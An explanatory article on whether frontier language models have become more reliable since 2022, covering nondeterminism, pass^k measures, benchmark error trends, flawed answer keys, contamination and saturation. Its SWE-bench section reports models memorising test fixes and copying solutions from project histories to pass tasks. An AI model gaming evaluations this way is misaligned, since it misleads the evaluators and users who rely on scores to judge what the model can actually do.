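# Have Frontier AI Models Become More Reliable Since 2022?

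## What reliability means for a language model, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers in the program until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The developer turns the model into an assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Unless the developer connects it to a search engine or a database, the model does not look up facts. It gives a true answer when the true continuation is also a probable one, which is very often but not always the case.

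OpenAI released such an assistant, ChatGPT, to the general public on November 30, 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Those of late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30.

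Error rates have fallen on most tests across these generations, but many researchers and users still call the models unreliable. Much of the dispute is about what "reliable" should mean and how many errors are acceptable.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The program picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so it picks a token with a 70% probability about seven times in ten. A different pick early in an answer can change the rest of it. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

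In practice it doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A company's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are small, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the answers then differ from that point on. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests gives identical outputs, but a single user can't control what everyone else is asking.

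Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports a Thinking Machines test of the effect, in which a thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different outputs. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Outputs can differ in wording but give the same answer, and if that answer is true, the variation is harmless.

Variation becomes a problem when it makes some answers right and others wrong. The economist Gary Smith gives an example in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*, published by Mind Matters. He asked Google's Gemini 3 for a drawing of a possum with five labelled body parts and got five correct labels. A day later he got six labels, again all correct. Smith had earlier written about GPT-5 failing the same prompt, and he suspected that Google had since trained its model on his example. Then he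 tried the original prompt again and the labels were wrong. A handful of drawings cannot establish an error rate, but they do show how little one trial reveals about reliability, since Smith would have seen only correct labels if he had stopped after two.

### Capability, reliability and how to count

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how dependably it does what is required across repeated use under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a weaker one can be very reliable within its range. A pocket calculator is an obvious example of a weaker but reliable system.

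The simplest measure of reliability is the error rate, the share of attempts that end in a wrong result. It is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester counted as an attempt, especially when a model abstains, meaning it declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its error rate is 10% of all the questions, 14% of those it answered, or 40% for a user who needed all 100 answered and so counts the declined questions as errors. A developer can lower the first two figures by making the model decline more often, which may or may not be what the user wants.

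Two further measures matter for tasks that someone will run more than once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service, where a company handles the same kind of request repeatedly and every failure affects a customer. The older pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on each attempt and discard the failures.

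If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) and a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5). The same error rate can therefore look nearly perfect or much less reliable, depending on the measure.

In a real test p is unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from recorded trials. If a model succeeds at a task in c of n trials, they divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials, then average the results over all tasks. With six successes in eight trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 96%.

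An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model can do reliably. In simulated retail conversations, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

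The same ambiguity appears in plainer reports. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in Rutgers Business Review, reports at least one incorrect estimate in over a quarter of cases when identical prompts were repeated ten times. Pass^10 was therefore below 75%, but that leaves open the error rate per attempt, which matters a great deal to a user who asks once. If the share of cases with an error were exactly a quarter, the rate could be as low as 2.5%, with one wrong estimate in each of those cases, or as high as 25%, with all ten wrong.

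Many recent tests concern agents, language models that act over several steps through tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Definitions of the word vary. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comparing an agent to an employee or intern one might hire, but prefers a different definition himself. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, the ordinary program that carries out the model's requests and controls what information it receives. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, it came to more than 500,000 lines. Infobae cites a university estimate that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop of request and execution. So when an agent's error rate falls, the model, the harness or both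 may have improved.

### The case that the systems are unreliable

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, the technology behind these models, are not enough on their own. In Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he had been complaining about hallucinations (false or unsupported statements presented as fact) for 22 years while others kept promising that a solution was near. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) describes him as believing that the technology is too flawed to be transformative.

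Marcus's most precise claim is narrower and concerns time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a new estimate of about sixteen hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which alarmed many readers. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure requires success only half the time, and that models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. The graph, he wrote, "does not address reliable performance". He does not deny that models have improved. In the same piece he calls Claude Code a real advance and Mythos awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors. But he credits much of the recent gain to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools, and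 doubts that it will carry over to fields where a program cannot check the answer. His argument is relevant to how far the trend will continue, but which component removed an error makes no difference to someone using the product today.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different complaint. *New Paper*, which they wrote with Rabanser, argues that reliability lags capability and will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it as a goal of its own. The evidence is a study of agents in which accuracy rose substantially over 18 months of releases but reliability rose only modestly. Accuracy here means how often an agent fails, while reliability covers whether it fails on the same tasks each time, whether rephrasing an instruction disrupts its performance, whether its stated confidence helps predict failure, and how much damage its failures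 do.

Marcus means something different by reliability, and treating the two complaints as one causes a fair amount of confusion. He asks for 95% or 99% success, which is a demand for a lower error rate, so any model that lowers its error rate has become more reliable in his sense. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that a lower error rate would not automatically raise the score. A model that goes from 80% to 95% success could meet much of Marcus's demand without improving on their measures, if the remaining 5% of failures occur at random and without warning.

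José Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia reached a sceptical conclusion about reliability from simpler evidence. Their 2024 study in Nature found that models had improved on hard questions but still failed some easy ones.

### The case that they have improved

Those who stress improvement have a strong argument that newer models can often solve the problems sceptics used as examples of failure. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed Gary Marcus's examples in February 2025 in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and about a year later GPT-4 could solve most of those. In early 2025 he found mistakes in tables that ChatGPT made for him. Todd noticed that Marcus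 had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and gave the same requests to o1. None of the mistakes Marcus had found appeared in o1's answers. For example, o1 listed all fifty US states in a table where GPT-4o had left out several.

This is suggestive evidence of a lower error rate, but it is weaker than it looks. Results on questions collected because a model failed them can hardly do anything but improve, and the old model would get some of them right on a second try by chance. Todd reports one conversation with o1 and no repetitions. He also grants that the new tables probably contained some errors, as he would expect from most human assistants, and that agents were not yet working well. The record does refute the prediction Marcus drew from each list. He read GPT-2's failures as a clear sign that it was time to invest in other approaches, but the next models in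 the same line fixed most of those failures.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools almost daily, dates a marked change in programming agents to November 2025. In a March 2026 post, he points to the public coding record of Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, whose contributions were sparse through mid-2025 and rose sharply from December (Willison, 2026). A count of contributions measures use, not errors directly. But a person with very little uninterrupted time would probably not keep using a tool whose mistakes wasted more time than it saved, so the record is indirect evidence that error rates had dropped enough to make the tools practical for that kind of work.

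Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, describes a similar experience. Until 2025, he and his colleagues wrote rules for each case and used the model only to draft text or extract a piece of data. A model left alone for ten steps in a row would declare a task finished without checking anything, or forget the middle of a long job. The column says that rules outside the model corrected these faults, which supports both Willison's observation and Marcus's explanation of it.

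Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described GPT-5 as like talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic. Smith used the possum to challenge that claim. Taken literally, it is a claim about capability, and an error rate of one in ten would not contradict it. According to Infobae, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restated in February 2026 his older hypothesis that ingenuity and new methods matter less than computing power, data and length of training. If he is right, and if reliability follows capability, developers should be able to reduce errors further by using more of the same inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that reliability follows capability.

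### Holding both views

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, fits neither camp. In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy answered that he had taken a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but then spent five years at Tesla on what he calls a march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and he says each nine takes the same amount of work. By his own uncertain count, Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years, and more remain.

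On this view, progress is real and continuous, but the product is still far away. Karpathy also applies this view to production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but not to casual programming, where a single error matters little.

Patel raised the serious objection that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense. Language models now provide these without extra work, he argued, so deploying them in a new field might be like taking a finished self-driving system to another city. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much really came without extra work and that the models still had many gaps. Neither had figures. The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb from one industry. Even if it holds, each nine need not take the same amount of time, because spending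 on AI has grown steeply and a larger effort could get through the nines faster.

### One pair of numbers and three questions

Suppose that an older model gets 20% of attempts wrong and a newer one 5%, and that attempts are independent.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong results in 1,000 requests | 200 | 50 |
| Pass@3 (at least one of three succeeds) | 99.2% | 99.99% |
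| Pass^10 (all ten succeed) | 11% | 60% |

The error rate has fallen fourfold but is still one in twenty. The improvement makes little difference to someone who keeps the best of three attempts. Someone who needs ten successes in a row used to get them rarely and now gets them more often than not, but still can't count on it. Optimists and sceptics can both quote this table accurately, but they are usually answering different questions: whether the error rate has fallen, whether it has fallen as fast as capability rose, and whether it is low enough for a given use.

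Whether the rate has fallen is the least disputed of these questions. Marcus acknowledges advances in coding, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a sceptical article from 2026, acknowledges that hallucinations may be rarer. Settling the question properly requires giving old and new models the same test, scored by the same rule, with questions that nobody chose because one of the models got them wrong.

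Comparing reliability with capability is harder because they have no common unit. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. They note that a straight line through their own results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, which is also Karpathy's rule. Like him, they offer this as an expectation and leave the outcome open. The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the scale. In percentage points, going from 20% to 5% error covers three quarters of the distance to perfection. Counted in nines, it is a gain of 0.6, and going from 5% to one error in a thousand takes another 1.7.

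Whether an error rate is low enough depends on what the model is used for, so a test alone cannot settle it. In *Are better models better?*, Evans divides tasks by whether a user can spot a mistake. A mistake in a draft email is easy to see and fix. He contrasts this with asking GPT-4o, in January 2025, how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The model gave a wrong number, then a different wrong number when he pointed it to the source, and it still failed after he supplied the document and told it where to look. Anthropic's Claude warned that it would probably hallucinate and declined to try, which was more useful for this purpose.

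Todd's complaint about Marcus also applies to Evans, who used a model that was already behind the frontier. But Evans's reasoning doesn't depend on which model he used. If a user can verify an answer only by redoing the work, cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% saves almost no effort, because every answer still needs checking. A Farnam Street podcast summary says more bluntly that current systems have no value for quantitative analysis while they make dozens of errors per page. Evans allows that models might eventually be right 99.99% of the time, and that it might then no longer matter whether they understand anything.

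Rabanser and colleagues give a similar figure. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think the way a system fails matters until its accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they do not think current agents are on course for that. They would accept much lower accuracy where a person reviews the output. Writers base such figures on different standards. Todd compares o1 with a human assistant, who also makes mistakes. Evans observes that fifty years of consumer computing have taught people to expect computers to be right. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation, which aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

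How much people check a model's answers can change as the model improves. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that fewer hallucinations do not reassure him, and the article raises the concern that people will stop checking once the tools are right often enough. Suppose a reader checks every answer from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and catches every error, so none get through. If the same reader trusts a model that is wrong 5% of the time enough to check only half its answers, 2.5% of all answers go out wrong. The reader is then worse off with the better model, even before considering whether its errors fall on the requests the reader makes most often (the operational profile) or on ones that never come up.

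## Comparing error rates on the same test across model generations

The most direct way to check whether errors have become rarer is to run successive models on the same test, called a benchmark, with the same answer key and scoring rule. Few benchmarks cover the whole period from 2022 to 2026, because developers tend to stop reporting results on a test once their models do well on it.

Three multiple-choice tests cover all or much of the period. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be impossible to answer with a web search. MedQA comes from the United States medical licensing examination. MMLU covers school and college subjects.

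| Test | Model | Error rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 72% | Separate source from the rows below |
| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 64% | 16 runs |
| | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 51% | 16 runs |
| | o1 (December 2024) | 24% | 16 runs, medium reasoning setting |
| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15% | 16 runs, medium reasoning setting |
| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 9% | 16 runs, highest reasoning setting |
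| | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3.7% | Different tester, extra-high reasoning setting |
| MedQA | Codex (2022) | 39.8% | Five solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step answers |
| | GPT-4 (2023) | 13.9% | Figure from an earlier study |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 5.3% | One prompt for all models, temperature zero |
| MMLU | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14% | Conditions may differ between the two rows |
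| | o3 (April 2025) | 7% | |

The rows from 2022 to 2025 describe models that newer ones have replaced. The GPQA figures up to GPT-5.2 come from *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a blog post that mostly repeats measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The MedQA series comes from Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (2026), and the MMLU scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and its comparison of GPT generations.

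The error rate fell on every test, by a factor of about 19 on GPQA Diamond, 7 on MedQA and 2 on MMLU. Differences in how the models were tested can't explain drops this large, but they do affect the measured change from one generation to the next.

A model's error rate depends partly on its reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's error rate on GPQA Diamond was 12% at the medium setting and 9% at the highest, so part of its apparent gain over GPT-5 came from letting the model write more before answering. A user on the default setting wouldn't get that part. A model's name can also cover several versions. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with an error rate of 18% on MMLU, against 14% for the March version. Either the update made the model slightly worse or the two scores come from different test conditions. A reader who sees only "GPT-4" can't tell which version the score belongs to.

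Scoring rules also affect error rates. In its GPQA runs, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that doesn't follow the required format, even if the chosen option is correct. Some models therefore score below random guessing. When a newer model follows the format more reliably, its error rate falls without any gain in scientific knowledge. This improvement is useful to a company whose software has to read the answer, but it matters little to a person reading the reply.

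Guessing has the opposite effect. With four options, a model that picks at random is wrong only 75% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its error rate is 0.75 × (1 − k). An error rate of 15% then means the model couldn't work out 20% of the answers. Correcting for guessing multiplies every error rate by the same factor, so it doesn't change the comparison between models.

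A larger problem is that most people don't supply four possible answers when they ask a question. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. Without them, the average error rate rose from 17.7% to 49.1%. Not all of the increase reflects missing knowledge, since one question asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth, which nobody can answer without seeing the statements. Grading errors may also have contributed because a language model graded the free-text answers, although an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. Even so, error rates from multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong on open questions.

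### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

How large an improvement looks depends on whether error rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference in percentage points is the number of errors avoided per hundred questions. The ratio shows how many times rarer errors have become, and each of Karpathy's nines is a tenfold fall in the error rate.

The log-odds of an error are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the error rate divided by the success rate. An error rate of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A fall in the error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the log-odds by 1.56.

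The reason for using log-odds is that scores move slowly near the top and bottom of a test. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is a model's general capability, b is the difficulty of the test and a sets how steeply scores rise. Rearranging this shows that the log-odds of a correct answer equal a(θ − b). Equal steps in capability therefore produce equal steps in log-odds, but the same steps produce large gains in percentage points in the middle of the curve and small ones at the ends.

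Two stretches of the GPQA Diamond series show how much the choice matters.

| | GPT-4 to o1 (21 months) | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (13 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 64% to 24% | 15% to 3.7% |
| Fall in percentage points | 40 | 11.3 |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.73 | 1.52 |

In percentage points, the earlier improvement was more than three times as large, so progress seems to have slowed sharply. As a ratio, the later improvement was larger. In log-odds, the earlier improvement was slightly larger but took eight months longer, so the later pace was faster. The later figures are less certain because the tester and reasoning setting changed, but the three scales would still give conflicting results if Astra's true error rate were one percentage point higher.

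Epoch AI compares GPT generations in percentage points and acknowledges the weakness of doing so. Going from 90% to 95% correct counts the same as going from 50% to 55%, though it is arguably harder and more significant. The first improvement halves the number of errors, while the second removes a tenth of them.

Percentage points are most useful to someone who pays to correct each mistake, because they show how many corrections are saved. The ratio is more useful for deciding how long to leave a model unsupervised. In the later stretch, errors fell from about one in 7 questions to one in 27. Log-odds are most useful for following a trend across the whole range of a test. For most arguments about reliability, the ratio seems best because users have to deal with whatever errors remain, though mistakes in the test distort it the most.

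### Mistakes in the answer key

A label error is a wrong or ambiguous entry in the answer key, which makes a correct answer count as a mistake. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong and those questions always count as mistakes, so that even a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 3%. If the measured rate falls from 20% to 5%, the true rate falls from 17% to 2%. Both fall by 15 percentage points, but the measured rate falls by a factor of 4 and the true rate by a factor of 8.5. If the next model halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate only falls from 5% to 4%.

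A label error rate of 3% is realistic. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier research that found at least 3.3% of labels wrong, on average, across ten common machine-learning tests, and an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Since o3's measured error rate on MMLU was about 7%, the test can hardly distinguish it from a perfect model, and the ratio of its error rate to GPT-4's is not meaningful.

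In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether faulty questions or answer keys explain all the remaining errors on old tests by cleaning fifteen popular benchmarks, mostly using a sample of each. They ran several leading models on every question and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. A perfect score should be possible on the cleaned tests, which they call "platinum" benchmarks.

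GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, had 26 bad questions and one wrong answer in a sample of 300. One bad question mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. On most of the benchmarks, flaws in the test accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The share was 77% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, but only 5% on high-school mathematics from MMLU and 10% on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to.

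The GSM8K result also shows that the assumption in the worked example is too strong. About 9% of the sampled questions were flawed, but the models got only 3.4% of the original questions wrong on average, and cleaning removed about half of those errors. The models must have matched the answer key on most of the flawed questions, either by reading ambiguous questions as their writers intended or by having seen the answers before. Subtracting the whole share of flawed questions from a measured error rate can therefore make a model look better than it is.

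Many genuine errors survived the cleaning:

| Errors on cleaned tests | GSM8K (274 questions) | MMLU high-school mathematics (268) | Winograd (195) | Average error rate over five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 | 22 | 10 | 2.40% |
| o1 (December 2024, high reasoning) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.75% |
| o3-mini (January 2025, high reasoning) | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3.18% |

These models are old, so the counts don't show what error rates are in 2026, but they support both sides of the earlier dispute. The average error rate on questions with a trustworthy answer key fell by a factor of three from GPT-4o to o1, so bad labels don't explain the improvement. But the newer and smaller o3-mini did worse overall than GPT-4o, largely because it made more errors on one set of 164 reading questions, where it got 35 wrong.

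Some of the surviving errors followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then added one because a fraction of a bus is impossible, even though 737 is already a whole number. Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this kind and found that the model made the mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. An average over a whole test would not reveal such an error rate to users whose requests trigger it.

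Medical tests show how hard it can be to decide whether the model or the answer key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran their twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions, and all twelve models' answers differed from the key on 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. For example, one question asks whether a particular index is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. All twelve models answered no, but the key's answer is yes.

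Agreement among models from six developers suggests that the key may be wrong but doesn't prove it, because the developers train their models on overlapping text and the models can share a misconception. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinicians judge the questions and say only that they warrant review. They also asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Opus could share the misconception too, so its judgment is weaker evidence than a doctor's. Even if all 107 keys were wrong, they would account for only 3.5 percentage points of the best model's 11.7% error rate.

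Harder tests also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one depends on the maximum number of cycles used in a metal fatigue calculation. The key is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard. The 99 questions were text-only physics problems that required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% can't be applied to the whole exam. It is still a large share, probably because few people can check questions at this level.

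Yeadon and colleagues also found errors that grading against the answer key had missed. Three models from 2026 wrote 237 solutions to 79 of the questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a mistake in the reasoning. Ordinary benchmark scoring counts these 24 as correct, although a student who wants to learn the derivation would consider them failures.

### Training on the test questions

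Questions from a public test can end up in the text developers use to train their models, which researchers call contamination. A model may then answer a question correctly because it was trained on it, and fail on a new question of the same difficulty. Contamination especially biases comparisons across generations, because a model from 2022 can't have been trained on a test published in 2023, but its successors may have been.

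Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to see whether it included the test questions, so they look for indirect signs. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the medical question. The two strongest models reconstructed about 26% of the questions. Averaged over all twelve models, the error rate was 11.6% on questions that a model could reconstruct and 19.0% on those it couldn't.

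If memory caused that whole gap, it would improve a leading model's overall score by about two percentage points. Some of the gap probably exists because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to reconstruct. But a model may also have seen questions that it fails to reconstruct, so two points is a rough estimate, not an upper limit. It is small compared with the 34-point fall in the MedQA error rate since 2022, but it matters when two models are a point apart.

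### The SWE-bench audits

Programming tests have both problems. SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a set of real bug reports from twelve open-source projects written in Python. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix. The tester then runs automatic checks that the model hasn't seen, and the fix counts as correct only if it passes all of them. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

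By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the checks required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. In one case, a working fix failed unless it included a function named "get_annotation".

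The audit also found that models had memorised parts of the test. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

Together, these flaws make the true error rate very hard to determine. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the test. If no model could pass any of them, a score of 80.9% would mean an error rate of about 3% on the 418 remaining problems, down from 10% six months earlier. But if the best model passed 31 of the flawed problems, as GPT-5.2 may have done, its error rate on the remaining ones would be about 11%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks.

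Scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks separately counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

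If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have been passing some of them. Some checks may have accepted incomplete fixes, which was the most common fault that the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' histories of past changes. The label errors in this test could therefore raise or lower a model's score, and subtracting a fixed percentage won't correct for them.

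Models almost certainly became better at programming over those eight months, since a rise of 57 percentage points is hard to attribute to flaws alone. Given the audits, any precise error rate is much less certain. Coding scores also depend on the harness around the model. When the Center for AI Safety adopted Pro, it used the same setup for every model, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

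### Saturation and the move to harder tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA Diamond is now saturated. The top two entries at Artificial Analysis are the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at two reasoning settings, and they differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than half a question. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The best score Vals AI recorded, 95.45%, corresponds to nine wrong answers out of 198. If four of those nine were faulty questions, the true error rate would be just over half the measured one.

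Developers and journalists then turn to a harder test, and the reported failure rate jumps. GPT-4 got 14% of MMLU wrong in 2023, and Epoch AI recorded GPT-5 getting 75% of Humanity's Last Exam wrong in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch's figures show the error rate falling from 64% for GPT-4 to 14% for GPT-5, but someone who read only about the newest test each time might conclude that models had become much less reliable. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam in Epoch's tables is now 55%, so a critic can still truthfully report that frontier models get nearly half the questions on a well-known test wrong.

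Harder tests don't always stay hard for long. GPT-5 solved 22% of the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% thirteen months later.

Moving to a new test also leaves the last few errors on the old one unexamined. Vendrow and colleagues describe a regular cycle in which scores on a benchmark start below 50% and level off at 90% to 95%, and the benchmark then falls out of use, with everyone assuming that the remaining errors are noise. Developers have little incentive to go from 95% to 100% on a test that nobody reports any more. For a user with simple requests, those last five points may matter more than any gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

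## Asking easy questions many times and in different words

A language model saves the most work on tasks that its user doesn't need to check. People usually judge which tasks those are by how difficult they are. Someone who hires an accountant to prepare a company's tax return doesn't first test whether she can add, because people who can do the hard task can nearly always do the easy one. If language models worked the same way, a user could test a model on some fairly hard requests and then trust it with everything easier.

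If users can't predict which easy questions a model will get wrong, they still have to check every answer, even if errors are rare. A benchmark that asks each question once, in one wording, shows only whether the model got it right that time. To find out whether users can stop checking, testers have to ask the same question many times and in different words.

### Larger models and easy questions in 2024

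The 2024 Nature study *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al.), from José Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia, looked for a range of tasks that users could safely leave unchecked. It compared models of several sizes from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built. Some models could only continue text, while developers had trained others further to follow instructions. The newest model was GPT-4, so the results describe a generation that is now more than three years old.

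The questions came from five domains: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming places near a given location, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rewriting a date in another format. Zhou and colleagues estimated how hard people would find each question, for example by counting the carries in an addition or the letters in an anagram. They sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and avoidance, which covers refusals and replies that don't address the question.

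Models did better on questions that people find easier, so human intuition about difficulty was a partial guide to accuracy. But the larger and more heavily trained models improved mainly on the hard questions. Even on the easiest questions, users could not assume that the answers would be right, or that a person checking them would catch the mistakes.

Models also became much less likely to avoid a question. Early models often failed to give any usable answer, but users at least knew to look elsewhere. Later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

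The results on wording were better. Zhou and colleagues phrased the questions in several natural ways and found that larger and more heavily trained models were less sensitive to the phrasing. Some sensitivity remained, on easy questions as well as hard ones. By this measure, the newer models were more reliable than the older ones, though the paper's title suggests the opposite.

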